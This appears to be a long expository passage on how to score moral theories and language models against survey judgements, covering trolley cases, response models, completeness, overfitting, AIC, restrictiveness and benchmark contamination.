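A prediction follows from a theory together with auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2024), in *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty*, recommend fitting and scoring rival models of choice in the same way, partly to reduce the number of such assumptions. Researchers should also write down their numbers and definitions before seeing any answers, and report the scores under each reasonable alternative to those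 choices.

In the footbridge case, a researcher's choice of probabilities should depend on the claim she is testing. A psychologist testing whether people reason like utilitarians should ask respondents how likely the man's body is to stop the trolley, then use each respondent's estimate to work out utilitarianism's verdict for that respondent. A philosopher testing whether utilitarianism is true should state the probability in the story and check that respondents believed it.

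A correct prediction can mislead, because people can agree with a theory's verdict without accepting the theory. Kahane (2015) notes in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that some dilemmas of this kind do not offer a genuine choice between a utilitarian option and a rule-based one, and argues that people who give the supposedly utilitarian answer are mostly applying commonsense moral ideas. The 85% who approve in switch agree with U's verdict on that case, but perhaps few of them are utilitarians.

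### Response models

To compare the original verdicts with the shares, the researcher could read "permits" as a prediction that everyone will approve and "forbids" as a prediction that nobody will. She then squares the gap between prediction and share for each case and takes the average:

U: (0.15² + 0.40² + 0.70² + 0.90²)/4 = 0.371

M: (0.15² + 0.60² + 0.30² + 0.10²)/4 = 0.121

M does much better than U, but it still has a larger error than a constant guess, even though it gets three majorities right. Guessing the average share, 0.4625, for every case gives an error of 0.082. Guessing 0.5 for every case, which requires no data, gives 0.083.

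M loses because the researcher has treated a theory about which acts are permissible as a claim that everyone agrees about them. If she adds a response model in which 80% of people approve of acts M permits and 20% approve of acts it forbids, the error falls to 0.046. This is well below the constant's error, but it measures the accuracy of M and the response model together.

U's error with the same response model is 0.196. No response model of this type can bring it below 0.082, because U gives the same verdict on every case and so predicts the same share for all of them. M's error could fall as low as 0.032 if the researcher chose 0.85 and 0.33 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, but she would have to look at the answers to choose those values. It is fairer to fix the values in advance or estimate them from other cases.

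A response model also implies something about how people behave, which the researcher can check. In a *tremble* model, a person follows a rule most of the time and otherwise picks an option at random. To produce shares of 0.8 and 0.2, people would have to follow M 60% of the time and choose at random between the two options the other 40%. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) observes that there is no reason to call random choices mistakes once they become the main source of behaviour. If each person did depart from M at random a fifth of the time, 32% would change their answer when asked again (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that only about 14% of people switched sides on similar dilemmas after a week, so most of the departures from M are probably lasting disagreements.

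*A Statistical Method for Empirical Testing of Competing Theories* (Imai and Tingley, 2012) models such disagreement with something similar to a latent class model, with one class for each competing theory. Suppose a third of people follow U, 52% follow M and the other 15% forbid all four acts. Then 85% will approve in switch and 33% in each of the other cases. M alone predicts the same shares if the response model sets the chance of approval at 0.85 for the act M permits and 0.33 for each act it forbids. To choose between the two accounts, the researcher therefore has to look at each person's whole set of answers. If a third of people follow U, a third will approve of all three acts that M forbids, but only about 4% (0.33³) will if everyone follows M and departs from it independently on each case.

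Spiliopoulos and Hertwig distinguish fixed errors, which are equally likely in every case, from *valuation errors*, which are more likely when the options are close in value. Studies of choices between gambles provide strong evidence for valuation errors, and people choosing between kidney patients also wavered most when the patients were closely matched. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used valuation errors to model 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine. Under their formula, which is the same as the Bradley-Terry model's, if one group of pedestrians is valued 2 higher than the other, the predicted chance that a visitor saves it is 88%.

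The choice of response model can affect which theory appears to predict better. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, a 2023 paper on models of risky choice, reports that the same core theory can yield opposite predictions under different assumptions about randomness. *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk* (2012) found systematic violations of the common assumption that the noise in a person's valuation of a gamble does not depend on other features of the problem. If M beats U under one reasonable response model and loses under another, the researcher does not yet know which theory predicts better.

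### What each score rewards

The table compares U, M and the constant guess on four scores. For U and M, the squared errors and log scores use the response model of 0.8 and 0.2.

| | U | M | Constant guess of 0.4625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majorities matched | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Individual answers matched | 46% | 71% | 54% |
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.196 | 0.046 | 0.082 |
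| Mean log score (higher is better) | −0.97 | −0.62 | −0.69 |
| Rank correlation | undefined | 0.77 | undefined |

*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are correct. The first two rows give it for majorities and for individual answers. Accuracy is easy to understand but can be high for uninteresting reasons. If 90% of the acts in a survey are atrocities, a model that condemns everything will match at least 90% of the majorities. Accuracy also treats a near miss as a complete failure. M would gain a fourth match if 11 of the 60 people who approved in the loop case changed their minds.

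Spiliopoulos and Hertwig also point out that accuracy ignores how close a model's predicted percentages are to the observed ones. Suppose people choose the first option 99% of the time in one task and 51% in another. A model that predicts 99% and 51% has the same accuracy as a model that predicts 51% and 99%, because both predict that the first option is the more likely choice in each task.

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig also used simulations to test whether accuracy identifies the right model. A simulated person used one rule for 50 choices between gambles with prizes from 0 to 100, but misperceived the prizes by random amounts. They then checked which of eight rules, applied without error, matched the most choices. When the misperceptions had a standard deviation of 20, the right rule matched the most choices in 70% of simulations if the person was maximising the average prize, but in only 50%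 if the person was choosing the gamble whose worst prize was higher.

*Mean squared error* uses the size of each miss, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her honest probability. Its main weakness is that a score is hard to interpret without a comparison. If every share in a survey lay between 0.4 and 0.6, guessing 0.5 each time would give an error of at most 0.01, which looks impressive beside M's 0.046. Squared error also treats equal gaps alike. Predicting 1% approval when the share is 6% adds as much error as predicting 50% when it is 55%, though the first prediction is wrong by a factor of six.

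The *log score* is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each answer people actually chose. In switch, M's predicted share of 0.8 earns

0.85 × ln 0.8 + 0.15 × ln 0.2 = −0.43

The log score also rewards honest probabilities, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more severely. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if U or M predicted unanimous approval in switch, a single dissenter would give it the worst possible score, even if that person had just clicked the wrong button. A response model that always assigns some probability to careless answers prevents this.

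*Rank correlation* measures whether the theory puts the cases in the right order. If *d* is the difference between a case's position in the theory's order and its position in the survey's, and there are *n* cases without ties, Spearman's version is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation equals 1 when the predicted order matches the observed order exactly and −1 when it is completely reversed. When there are ties, as in M's predictions, the researcher gives tied cases their average rank and calculates an ordinary correlation on the ranks. This score suits theories that only compare acts, but it ignores the size of the predictions. A model that predicts 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% approval scores 1 if the order is right, whatever the actual approval rates. Four cases have only 24 possible orders, so a random guess scores 1 about 4% of the time. The score is undefined for U, which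 ranks no case above another.

### How much of the achievable improvement a theory delivers

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, propose a way to put errors in context. They compare the theory with a naive guess and with the best possible prediction from the same information. A theory's *completeness* is

(naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best possible error)

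Suppose a researcher predicts individual yes-or-no answers. Guessing 0.5 every time gives a mean squared error of 0.25, and her theory gives 0.19. Because people disagree, even predicting the exact share of yes answers for every case would give an error of 0.13. The theory's completeness is (0.25 − 0.19)/(0.25 − 0.13), or 50%, which means it achieves half of the possible improvement over guessing 0.5.

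The best possible error plays the same role as the noise ceiling. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it with a *lookup table*, which predicts each answer as the average of earlier answers to the same question. In one application, 179 students gave the sure amount of money they would accept in place of each of 50 gambles. Expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each prize by its probability, had an error of 99.67. Prospect theory, which allows people to distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, had an error of 67.38. This was close to the lookup table's error of 65.58, while the naive error was 103.81. Expected utility theory was therefore 11% complete and prospect theory 95%.

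For the four trolley cases, we can use the constant guess as the naive prediction and treat the shares as exact, so the best possible error is zero. M is 44% complete with the response model of 0.8 and 0.2. Without a response model, M's completeness is −48%, because it predicts worse than the constant guess.

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, explains how to interpret completeness. Low completeness means that a better theory could predict more accurately from the same information. High completeness with a large error means that further progress requires new information, such as respondents' religion. But new information also lowers the best possible error. If knowing religion reduced it from 0.13 to 0.10 in the first example, the same theory would be only 40% complete.

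For a moral example, we can use data from Agrawal and colleagues, who estimated three models from 80% of visitors' decisions and tested them on the rest. The "Utilitarian" model gives each of the 20 types of character a value estimated from visitors' choices, and adds up the values in each group. It can value an executive above a homeless man, so it represents visitors' weighting of characters rather than utilitarianism. The "Deontological" model has one penalty for swerving and another for saving people who cross illegally. The "Hybrid" model uses both the character values and the penalties.

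A lookup table matched 80.4% of decisions, but Agrawal and colleagues built and tested it on the same answers. For a dilemma with a single answer, such a table is always right, so 80.4% is too high. A neural network, a flexible program that learns patterns without any moral theory, matched 76.8% of new decisions, and a better program might do better still. The best achievable accuracy therefore probably lies between the two. Taking a coin toss as the naive guess, I get these ranges:

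| Model | Accuracy | Completeness if 80.4% is the best possible | Completeness if 76.8% is the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% | 43% | 49% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% | 72% | 82% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 84% | 96% |

Agrawal and colleagues then looked for principles the Hybrid lacked. Its largest error was on a dilemma in which over 99% of 649 participants chose to kill four people to spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did so, which suggests a fault in the data. They therefore concentrated on cases where the Hybrid disagreed with the neural network, which smooths out such anomalies. These cases showed that participants usually save humans over animals even if the humans are crossing illegally and the car must swerve. After four rounds of adding such principles, their model matched the network's 76.8%.

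Completeness depends on the cases as well as the theory. When Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model of how people play unfamiliar games, it was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another, where one choice was clearly much better than the rest. A moral theory would probably also look more complete on a survey full of easy cases.

Completeness can also be high because a theory is flexible. The usual measure uses the version of the theory that fits best, whereas *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes averaging over all the versions the theory allows. Suppose M's defender says only that people depart from M at some rate between 0 and 50%. The best-fitting rate is about 29%, which makes M 54% complete. Averaging over all the rates in that range, with equal weight, makes M only 26% complete. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) instead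 reports completeness alongside a measure of how much a theory rules out, which is one of several ways to penalise flexibility.

### How certain the difference is

M's error is lower than U's by 0.15 (0.196 − 0.046), but other people or other cases might have produced a different gap. The researcher should put an interval on the difference rather than on each score, because both theories face the same answers and an unusual case can raise or lower both errors. For the gambling study, Fudenberg and colleagues report standard errors of 4.00 for the naive guess and 4.50 for expected utility. The two errors differ by only about 4, but these separate standard errors don't show whether the difference is due to chance.

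She can estimate the interval with a *bootstrap*, which imitates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the data:

1. Draw 100 people at random from the 100 respondents, putting each one back before the next draw, and keep all of each person's answers together. Some people will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw four cases from the four in the same way.
3. Calculate the shares for those cases among those people, score both theories and subtract one error from the other. If she estimated the response model from these answers, she must estimate it again here.
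4. Repeat the process several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Most of M's lead over U comes from one case, transplant. U's squared error minus M's is 0 in switch, −0.12 in loop, 0.24 in footbridge and 0.48 in transplant, an average of 0.15. If the researcher replaces transplant with a second case like switch and rescores, the average falls to 0.03. Resampling only the people would not show this. It would give an interval for the average difference no wider than about 0.09 to 0.21, and M would seem to be the clear winner.

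Resampling the cases gives an interval of about −0.06 to 0.36, and M does no better than U in one of every eight resamples. Resampling the people too widens the interval only slightly. It is still too narrow, because a bootstrap works poorly with four cases. The usual small-sample formula gives −0.27 to 0.57, so the survey does not establish that M would predict better than U on other cases of this kind.

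Adding more respondents would hardly help. If the differences between cases stayed as variable as they are here, the researcher would need about 25 cases for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.15. When she resamples, she should treat several versions of one story as a single item, since they tend to favour the same theory.

How a researcher splits the data also determines which predictions the interval applies to. Fudenberg and colleagues split the answers about gambles at random, so the same 50 gambles appeared in both the data used to fit each model and the data used to test it. Their standard errors therefore measure uncertainty about how well the models predict further answers about those gambles, and would probably be larger for predictions about new gambles.

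## Guarding against overfitting

A researcher could make both theory U, the simple utilitarian one, and theory M, which forbids using people as a means, match the majority on all four trolley cases by adjusting a probability or a definition. If she made the adjustments after seeing the answers, the perfect scores are weak evidence of how either theory would do on a fifth case. A model *overfits* when it matches the judgements it was fitted to so closely, including any flukes, that it predicts new ones worse than a simpler model would.

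Suppose a principle agrees with the public on 90% of cases, and its disagreements on the other 10% are accidents of wording or sampling. In a survey of 20 cases, it matches 18. Its defender adds an exception for each miss, and the revised principle matches all 20. But each exception also covers cases outside the survey. If each applies to a different 5% of future cases, together they reverse the principle's verdicts on 10% of them, where the original verdicts would have matched the public 90% of the time. The revised principle will then match the public on 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%, of new cases, while the original would still match on 90%.

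### Ethics by counterexample

Powers argues that moral philosophers risk overfitting whenever they revise a principle to deal with a counterexample, and that they have no agreed way of guarding against it. Counterexamples are plentiful. She counts 25 cases under "trolley problem" in the index of one book by the philosopher Frances Kamm, many with variations.

Her main illustration is Immanuel Kant's view of marriage. Kant held that we must always treat humanity, in any person, as an end and never merely as a means. This principle doesn't distinguish between men and women, yet Kant also accepted that husbands were superior to their wives. Powers does not claim to know how he reached this view, but she describes how a model-builder could have reached it. People around Kant thought unequal marriages unremarkable. A model-builder who took their verdict as data would find that it conflicted with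 the principle, and could remove the conflict by adding a clause saying that husbands are superior.

The clause is *ad hoc*, meaning that nothing else in the theory supports it. A theorist who is always willing to add such clauses can accommodate any verdict, so she deserves little credit when her theory fits the verdicts. The clause also leads to bad predictions, since it implies that inequality between the sexes in income and public life is acceptable too. Finally, it hides bad data by removing the conflict between the original principle and the neighbours' verdict, which was a reason to doubt the neighbours.

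### Holding out whole families of cases

Scientists often guard against overfitting with a *holdout*, which is data they set aside while building a model and then use to test it. Powers doubts that this will work in ethics, because it isn't clear which cases to hold back or whether ethicists have enough good data to spare any.

Surveys largely solve the problem of too little data. A philosopher who relies on her own judgement cannot hold back the footbridge case, because she already knows what she thinks about it. A survey researcher can ask people who have never heard of the theory to write new cases, then collect answers to them after the theorist has fixed every definition and exception. The researcher should use each set of held-out cases only once, because if the theorist revises the theory after seeing the result, those cases become part of the data the theory is fitted to.

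Which cases to hold out depends on what the theory is meant to predict. A lookup table of survey answers predicts new people's answers to old cases about as well as anything can, but it predicts nothing about a case it doesn't contain. New people's answers to old cases therefore can't show whether a theory extends to new kinds of cases. Neither can answers to new versions of an old story, if the theory includes an exception written for that story. To test whether the theory extends that far, the researcher has to hold out a whole family of cases, such as all trolley cases, fit the theory to cases about medicine, promises, driving and rescue, and test it on the trolley cases. She can then repeat this with each of the other families.

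Studies of risky choice suggest that it matters whether a theory is tested on new kinds of cases. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) tested economic theories and flexible machine-learning programs on sets of gambles they had not been fitted to. According to Liang, the programs predicted better within a set but worse across sets, and the theories had the advantage when the new set contained different gambles. She adds that economists need more evidence to know how general this is. Moral theories may not show the same advantage, but a researcher who splits survey answers at random could not find out whether they do.

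Each family counts as roughly one test, however many cases it contains. Suppose a theory matches 90%, 85%, 85%, 80% and 50% of the verdicts in five held-out families. The average is 78%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 98%. The 50% is probably more useful than the average because it identifies a kind of case the theory doesn't handle.

Surveys do much less to answer Powers's doubt about whether the data are *good*. If someone had surveyed Kant's neighbours about women's wages or women holding office, the clause about husbands would probably have predicted their answers very well. Testing a theory on held-out judgements protects against fitting random error, but not against a prejudice that also appears in those judgements, and it can even make a theory that includes the prejudice look better.

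### Cases that a simple rule can generate

Powers therefore proposes that ethicists revise a model mainly in response to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. She takes the idea from Gettier cases in the theory of knowledge, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Her students can usually invent new Gettier cases in five minutes, which suggests that a simple rule can generate them.

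The recipe "someone can harm one person to save many" produces both the switch case and the footbridge case. Powers would revise a model built for switch if it gave a clearly wrong answer about footbridge. She is less sure about Kamm's Tractor Case, in which a deadly tractor is also heading for the five people on the track. If the bystander diverts the trolley, it will hit one person, and hitting that person will stop the tractor. In Tractor Case II, the trolley instead presses a switch as it turns away, which stops the tractor, so hitting the one person plays no part in saving the five. Powers suspects that the recipe needs an extra clause to produce these cases. If a model gives a bad answer about them, perhaps the mistake was to apply it to them. A moral *law* could not be defended this way, because it has to hold in every case.

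Powers concedes that some odd cases may be very important for other reasons, and the tractor cases are plausible candidates. They differ mainly in whether hitting the one person helps to save the five, so comparing them isolates a consideration that ordinary cases mix with others. Astronomers had a similar reason to care about a tiny irregularity in Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory could not explain and Einstein's could. The proposal could also be abused. "Someone can harm one person to save many" seems to describe both tractor cases well enough, but a theorist who dislikes the answers could choose a narrower recipe that excludes the cases.

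She can avoid this by stating the recipe before she sees any answers. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* similarly requires theorists to say in advance which situations a theory covers. The survey can still include the odd cases, scored separately.

### Whether noisy judgements favour simple principles

Another approach is to keep all the cases but not expect a theory to fit every one. The 2013 blog post *Ethical Intuitions and the Data/Phenomena Distinction* suggests that a theory should explain the patterns behind our intuitions, just as a scientific theory explains a regularity rather than each instrument reading. A commenter replied that this requires a method for getting from the intuitions to the patterns.

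*Why Health Is Not Special*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2002), describes a way to guard against overfitting based on fitting curves to data. Moral intuitions are the data points, moral principles are the curve, and the gaps between them are errors. To compare two sets of principles, Hanson multiplies how probable each set makes the observed intuitions by its *prior*, which is how probable the set seemed before anyone looked at the intuitions. Priors usually favour simpler principles.

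The expected size of the errors can then decide the result. Suppose the researcher's prior favours a simple principle over a complex one by 10 to 1. She compares their predictions with average ratings, and the squared misses add up to 8 for the simple principle and 2 for the complex one. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the ratings favour the complex principle by a factor of

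e^((8 − 2)/2σ²)

If σ is 1 point, this factor is about 20, which outweighs the prior in favour of the simple principle. If σ is 2 points, the factor is only about 2, and the simple principle remains more probable. The larger the errors are, the more likely it is that the complex principle's extra detail is fitting them.

A bigger survey reduces random error, so it weakens this argument for simplicity. However, Hanson is mostly concerned with errors that people share. He argues that our ancestors cared for sick allies partly to show loyalty, and that evolution left us unaware of this motive. Many philosophers distrust intuitions that arose by historical accident or that conceal a bias towards oneself or one's group, and he thinks intuitions about health care have both faults. He recommends fitting principles mainly to intuitions about other subjects and then applying those principles to health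 care. Expecting more error would push us towards simpler and more general principles, which "might, but need not" lead all the way to utilitarianism.

Simplicity is a poor defence against shared errors, though. "Help your own group first" is very simple, but it would fit the judgements of people biased towards their own group. Hanson's theorist guards against such errors by giving suspect intuitions less weight, and that protection depends on Hanson's evolutionary story being right.

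In *Moral Theory* (2023), the first chapter of a planned book, the philosopher Douglas Portmore denies that simplicity is in itself a virtue of theories. He recognises only four explanatory virtues: modesty, coherence, unifying power and predictive power. He still warns against overfitting, and equally against underfitting, where a theory is too crude to capture a real pattern. He also holds that we are justified in believing things are as they seem until we have grounds for doubt, so he starts with more trust in intuitions than Hanson does.

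Much of their disagreement disappears if simplicity is only a means to better prediction. A researcher can then prefer the simpler theory when she has few or noisy answers, and drop that preference if the complex theory predicts held-out families better. Ross believed in several basic duties that no single principle explains, and on this view the number of duties would not in itself count against his theory. Powers similarly allows simplicity to break ties between otherwise equally good theories.

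Anyone who wants simplicity for its own sake needs a further argument, such as that the moral truth is likely to be simple. Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that moral realism, broadly the view that there are moral facts to discover, most naturally justifies the search for simplicity and similar virtues in a moral theory. If there are no such facts, the search may have no justification. Psychologists can ignore this dispute because they want simple models only insofar as these help them predict or understand what people say.

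### Charging for adjustable parts

When a model assigns probabilities to answers, statisticians can put a price on its complexity. The best-known method is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of parameters, the quantities that the researcher adjusts to fit the answers, and *L* is the probability that the fitted model gives to those answers. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model is a ban on using people as a means, with two parameters, the chance that people approve of acts it permits and the chance that they approve of acts it forbids. It has a log-likelihood, ln *L*, of −6.0. A second model adds four exceptions, each with its own chance of approval, and reaches −4.5. Their scores are

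2 × 2 − 2 × (−6.0) = 16

2 × 6 − 2 × (−4.5) = 21

so the simpler model wins. The exceptions improved the log-likelihood by 1.5, but they needed to improve it by more than 4. The reason for the charge is that even a useless parameter will fit some of the noise. On average, it raises the log-likelihood of the old answers by about half a point and lowers that of equally many new answers by about the same amount, so each parameter makes the model look about one point better than it is.

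AIC counts only the parameters in the final model. A philosopher who tries 20 definitions of "using someone as a means" and keeps the best has fitted her theory to the survey answers without adding any parameters.

AIC's penalty for each parameter also becomes negligible in very large surveys, because it stays the same while the log-likelihood grows with every answer. With 15 million answers, an average log-likelihood improvement of 0.0002 per answer offsets the penalty for 3,000 extra parameters. When Agrawal and colleagues compared models of the Moral Machine decisions, a neural network with over 3,000 parameters had a better AIC than a model with 22. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* notes that holdouts also favour more flexible models as the data grow, because overfitting becomes less of a danger.

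### How many datasets a theory could have fitted

A theory can also pass a holdout test because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. With yes-or-no verdicts, a researcher can check this by counting the patterns of verdicts the theory could match. Four trolley cases have 16 possible patterns of majority verdicts. U always permits the diversions in switch and loop, but its defender can get either verdict on footbridge and either verdict on transplant by adjusting the probabilities, so U can match four of the 16 patterns. M's defender can change only the verdict on loop, by redefining "means", so M can match two. Both match the actual majorities, but M's success is a little more impressive because M could have matched fewer patterns.

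This count, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991, leaves out near misses. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* accounts for them with a measure called *restrictiveness*. The researcher generates many random datasets that obey a few basic constraints. For each one, she finds the version of the theory that fits best and divides its error by the error of a naive guess. The average of these ratios is the theory's restrictiveness. It is 0 for a theory that can fit every dataset perfectly and 1 for a theory that never improves on the guess.

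The paper applied the measure to prospect theory, using real and random valuations of 25 gambles. Each random valuation had to lie between the gamble's two prizes, and a better gamble could not be valued below a worse one. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over the naive guess that prospect theory achieves on the real valuations.

| What the researcher can adjust | Parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
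|---|---|---|---|
| The value of money and two features of how people weight probabilities | 3 | 95% | 0.29 |
| Both probability features | 2 | 91% | 0.49 |
| The value of money and one probability feature | 2 | 84% | 0.43 |
| The value of money only | 1 | 18% | 0.81 |

The full theory achieves 95% of the possible improvement on the real data, but it also achieves 71% on random data, so the 95% is less remarkable than it looks. Dropping the parameter for the value of money lowers completeness by only four percentage points, and the resulting theory rules out far more possible data. The two middle rows show that models with the same number of parameters can differ in flexibility. AIC doesn't account for this difference because its penalty depends only on the number of parameters.

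A theory's measured restrictiveness depends on which datasets count as possible. Slightly different ways of drawing the random valuations gave restrictiveness values between 0.17 and 0.41 for the full theory. In a moral survey, the researcher would have to decide, for example, whether to include datasets in which people approve of an act more when it kills more people. Including them would make almost any sensible theory look restrictive.

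A stricter test fits none of a theory's parameters to the new data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* took parameter values from earlier research instead. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, while a rival theory, disappointment aversion, kept only 3%. A psychologist could likewise use published studies to set the weights that people give to intentions and outcomes before she runs her own study.

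### Finding what a simple model misses

A model can also be too simple, and a researcher who wants to improve it would naturally start with its largest errors. This is risky in a big dataset. If the true share who approve is *f*, the model predicts *g*, and random error in the observed share has variance σ², the expected squared miss is

(*f* − *g*)² + σ²

Among thousands of cases, some will have very large random errors, and those cases will tend to be at the top of the list of misses. A researcher who adds a factor to explain each one is overfitting.

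Agrawal and colleagues compared their model with a neural network's predictions as well as with the raw answers. They used 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians a car should spare. The network's only inputs were which characters were on each side, where the car was heading and who was crossing legally. Because it was trained on millions of decisions, one odd result had little influence on its predictions. When trained on small samples, it predicted less accurately than the simple models, so the method needs a great deal of data.

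In one dilemma, the car is heading for an old woman and a pregnant woman who are crossing illegally, while a dog and a cat are crossing legally on the other side. The Hybrid predicted that 59% of participants would choose to kill the women, and the network predicted 26%, but only 5% of 924 did. In 12 similar dilemmas, between 15% and 36% of participants chose to kill the humans, so the network's prediction was probably closer to the truth than the observed 5%. The Hybrid's prediction was still too high, but by less than the 5% figure implies.

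The table shows which factors Agrawal and colleagues added in each of their four rounds.

| Round | Factors added | Accuracy on held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None (the Hybrid) | 75.6% |
| 1 | Humans or animals, young or old, fit or overweight, more or fewer, male or female, high or low status | 76.0% |
| 2 | Pregnant women or doctors against other people, and finer contrasts of age | 76.4% |
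| 3 | Combinations of two factors, including swerving and legality | 76.4% |
| 4 | Combinations of three | 76.8% |

Unlike the network, the final model has factors and weights that people can read. But it beat the Hybrid by only 1.2 percentage points, so a researcher who cares more about understanding than prediction might reasonably stop after the first round.

Because such an extensive search may turn up flukes, Agrawal and colleagues tested three of the patterns in preregistered experiments with 2,086 new participants. In all 18 comparisons, people choosing between a human and a dog saved the human less often if the human was a criminal. People were also more willing to excuse children for crossing illegally when no adult was with them, though one of the four predicted differences was not significant. At crossings without a signal, people treated men and overweight people in the car's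 path almost as if they were crossing illegally, but gave women and athletes more benefit of the doubt.

These patterns are therefore unlikely to be noise, but the evidence for them comes from one family of cases. Agrawal and colleagues held out whole dilemmas, so the model could not succeed by memorising them, but those dilemmas had the same characters and car as the ones used to fit the model. Neither their study nor the new experiments show whether the factors would predict judgements about kidney allocation or lifeboat dilemmas.

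The finding about criminals also shows why a philosopher needs more than these tools. Agrawal and colleagues improved the model's predictions by exempting criminals from its rule that humans come before animals. A psychologist should keep the exemption, but a philosopher who added it to a theory of what is right, because the public judges that way, would repeat the mistake in Powers's Kant example.

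## Testing language models against human judgements

Agrawal and colleagues' neural network contained no moral principles, yet it predicted Moral Machine decisions better than the principle-based models they started with. Large language models are ethical models of the same general kind. A researcher can describe almost any case to one in ordinary words, get a verdict, and score it against human judgements in the same way she would score a verdict from utilitarianism.

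A good score means something different for a language model than for an ethical theory. A philosopher who states a theory before a survey risks being contradicted by the answers. A language model's developers have already trained it on an enormous amount of text in which people judge one another, and have usually adjusted it again using people's ratings of its replies, so we should expect some resemblance to human judgement. The training text may even include the survey's cases and their published results. A language model also has no stated principles from which anyone could work out its verdict on a new case, so researchers have to run it on the case to find out.

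### Getting a verdict from a language model

A language model's answer to the same question can vary with the wording, the order of the options and chance. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, therefore asked about each scenario 60 times, using three formats, both orders of the options and ten repetitions of each combination. If 42 of the 60 answers favour breaking a rule, the model's score for that scenario is 0.70.

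That figure measures how often one program gives an answer, not how many people would give it. Comparing it with the share of people who approve requires a response model, in this case the assumption that the program's answers vary as much as people's do. The researcher could instead ask the program to predict what share of Canadians would approve. This is a different task, and a program might do well at one and badly at the other.

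When a model gave no valid answer in one of the formats, for example because it refused, Sauter and Schirmer scored that format as 0.5. Most of their models rarely refused, but a model that refused every question would have scored the same as an evenly divided population.

### Early programs and benchmarks

The first attempts used small programs and a single expert. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes one such program, MedEthEx. A medical ethicist trained it by rating how strongly four duties applied to each possible response to a case and saying which response was right. The program then worked out a rule that reproduced all her verdicts. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it predicted what its trainer would say.

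In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a large collection of short, labelled scenarios. It has five parts, on commonsense morality, deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. A model's score is the share of labels it matches. A year later, Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced Delphi, a language model they had trained on 1.75 million moral judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Delphi's verdicts could therefore represent, at most, the views of such workers.

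Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that predicting popular verdicts is not moral competence. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would also reproduce their mistakes. This is a good objection to using Delphi to find out what is right, but a psychologist would want the model to reproduce people's mistakes.

### Cases the model has already read

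ETHICS and many similar collections are online, where developers gather training text. Suppose a model was trained on half the cases in a benchmark and matches 98% of the labels on those, but only 76% on the rest. Its overall score is 87%, but it would match only about 76% on new cases. Holdouts are meant to prevent this problem, but here somebody else chose the training data, and the researcher usually cannot inspect it.

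Kilov and colleagues tried to measure how much familiar cases inflate language models' performance. They gave 12 cases from published collections to six models and 22 members of the public. Each had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and state what other information would be useful. Another 590 people, recruited through Prolific and mostly living in the United States or Canada, compared pairs of answers without being told to prefer any particular verdict. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o's Bradley-Terry score for picking out relevant features was 0.33 higher than the human respondents' score, which means raters would prefer its answer about 58% of the time.

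Kilov and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 12 unpublished scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time 586 people, 73% of them in the United Kingdom, rated the answers. Three models were now significantly worse than the public at picking out relevant features. The lowest score, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, implies that raters would prefer its answer only about 41% of the time.

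The reversal suggests that standard cases overstate what these models can do, but it doesn't show that memory is the reason. The new scenarios were harder as well as unfamiliar, and different people rated the answers. GPT-4o, one of the models under test, had also rewritten the scenarios. To isolate the effect of familiarity, a researcher would need the same pool of raters to judge answers to published and unpublished cases, each with and without irrelevant detail.

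The human benchmark was also unusually strong, because Kilov and colleagues selected the best of several answers to each case. Their raters represent only Prolific members in a few English-speaking countries, and the ratings measure only which answers seem well reasoned. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their ranking is out of date, although published cases have had even more time to enter the training data of later models.

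The safest remedy is to write new cases after the developers have finished training the model, and to keep them off the internet. Changing the names in an old case is not enough, since a model can still recognise the footbridge case. Paraphrasing can still show that a model's agreement with human judgements depends on the wording. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Albrecht and others, who reversed models' verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content.

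### The same verdict on different grounds

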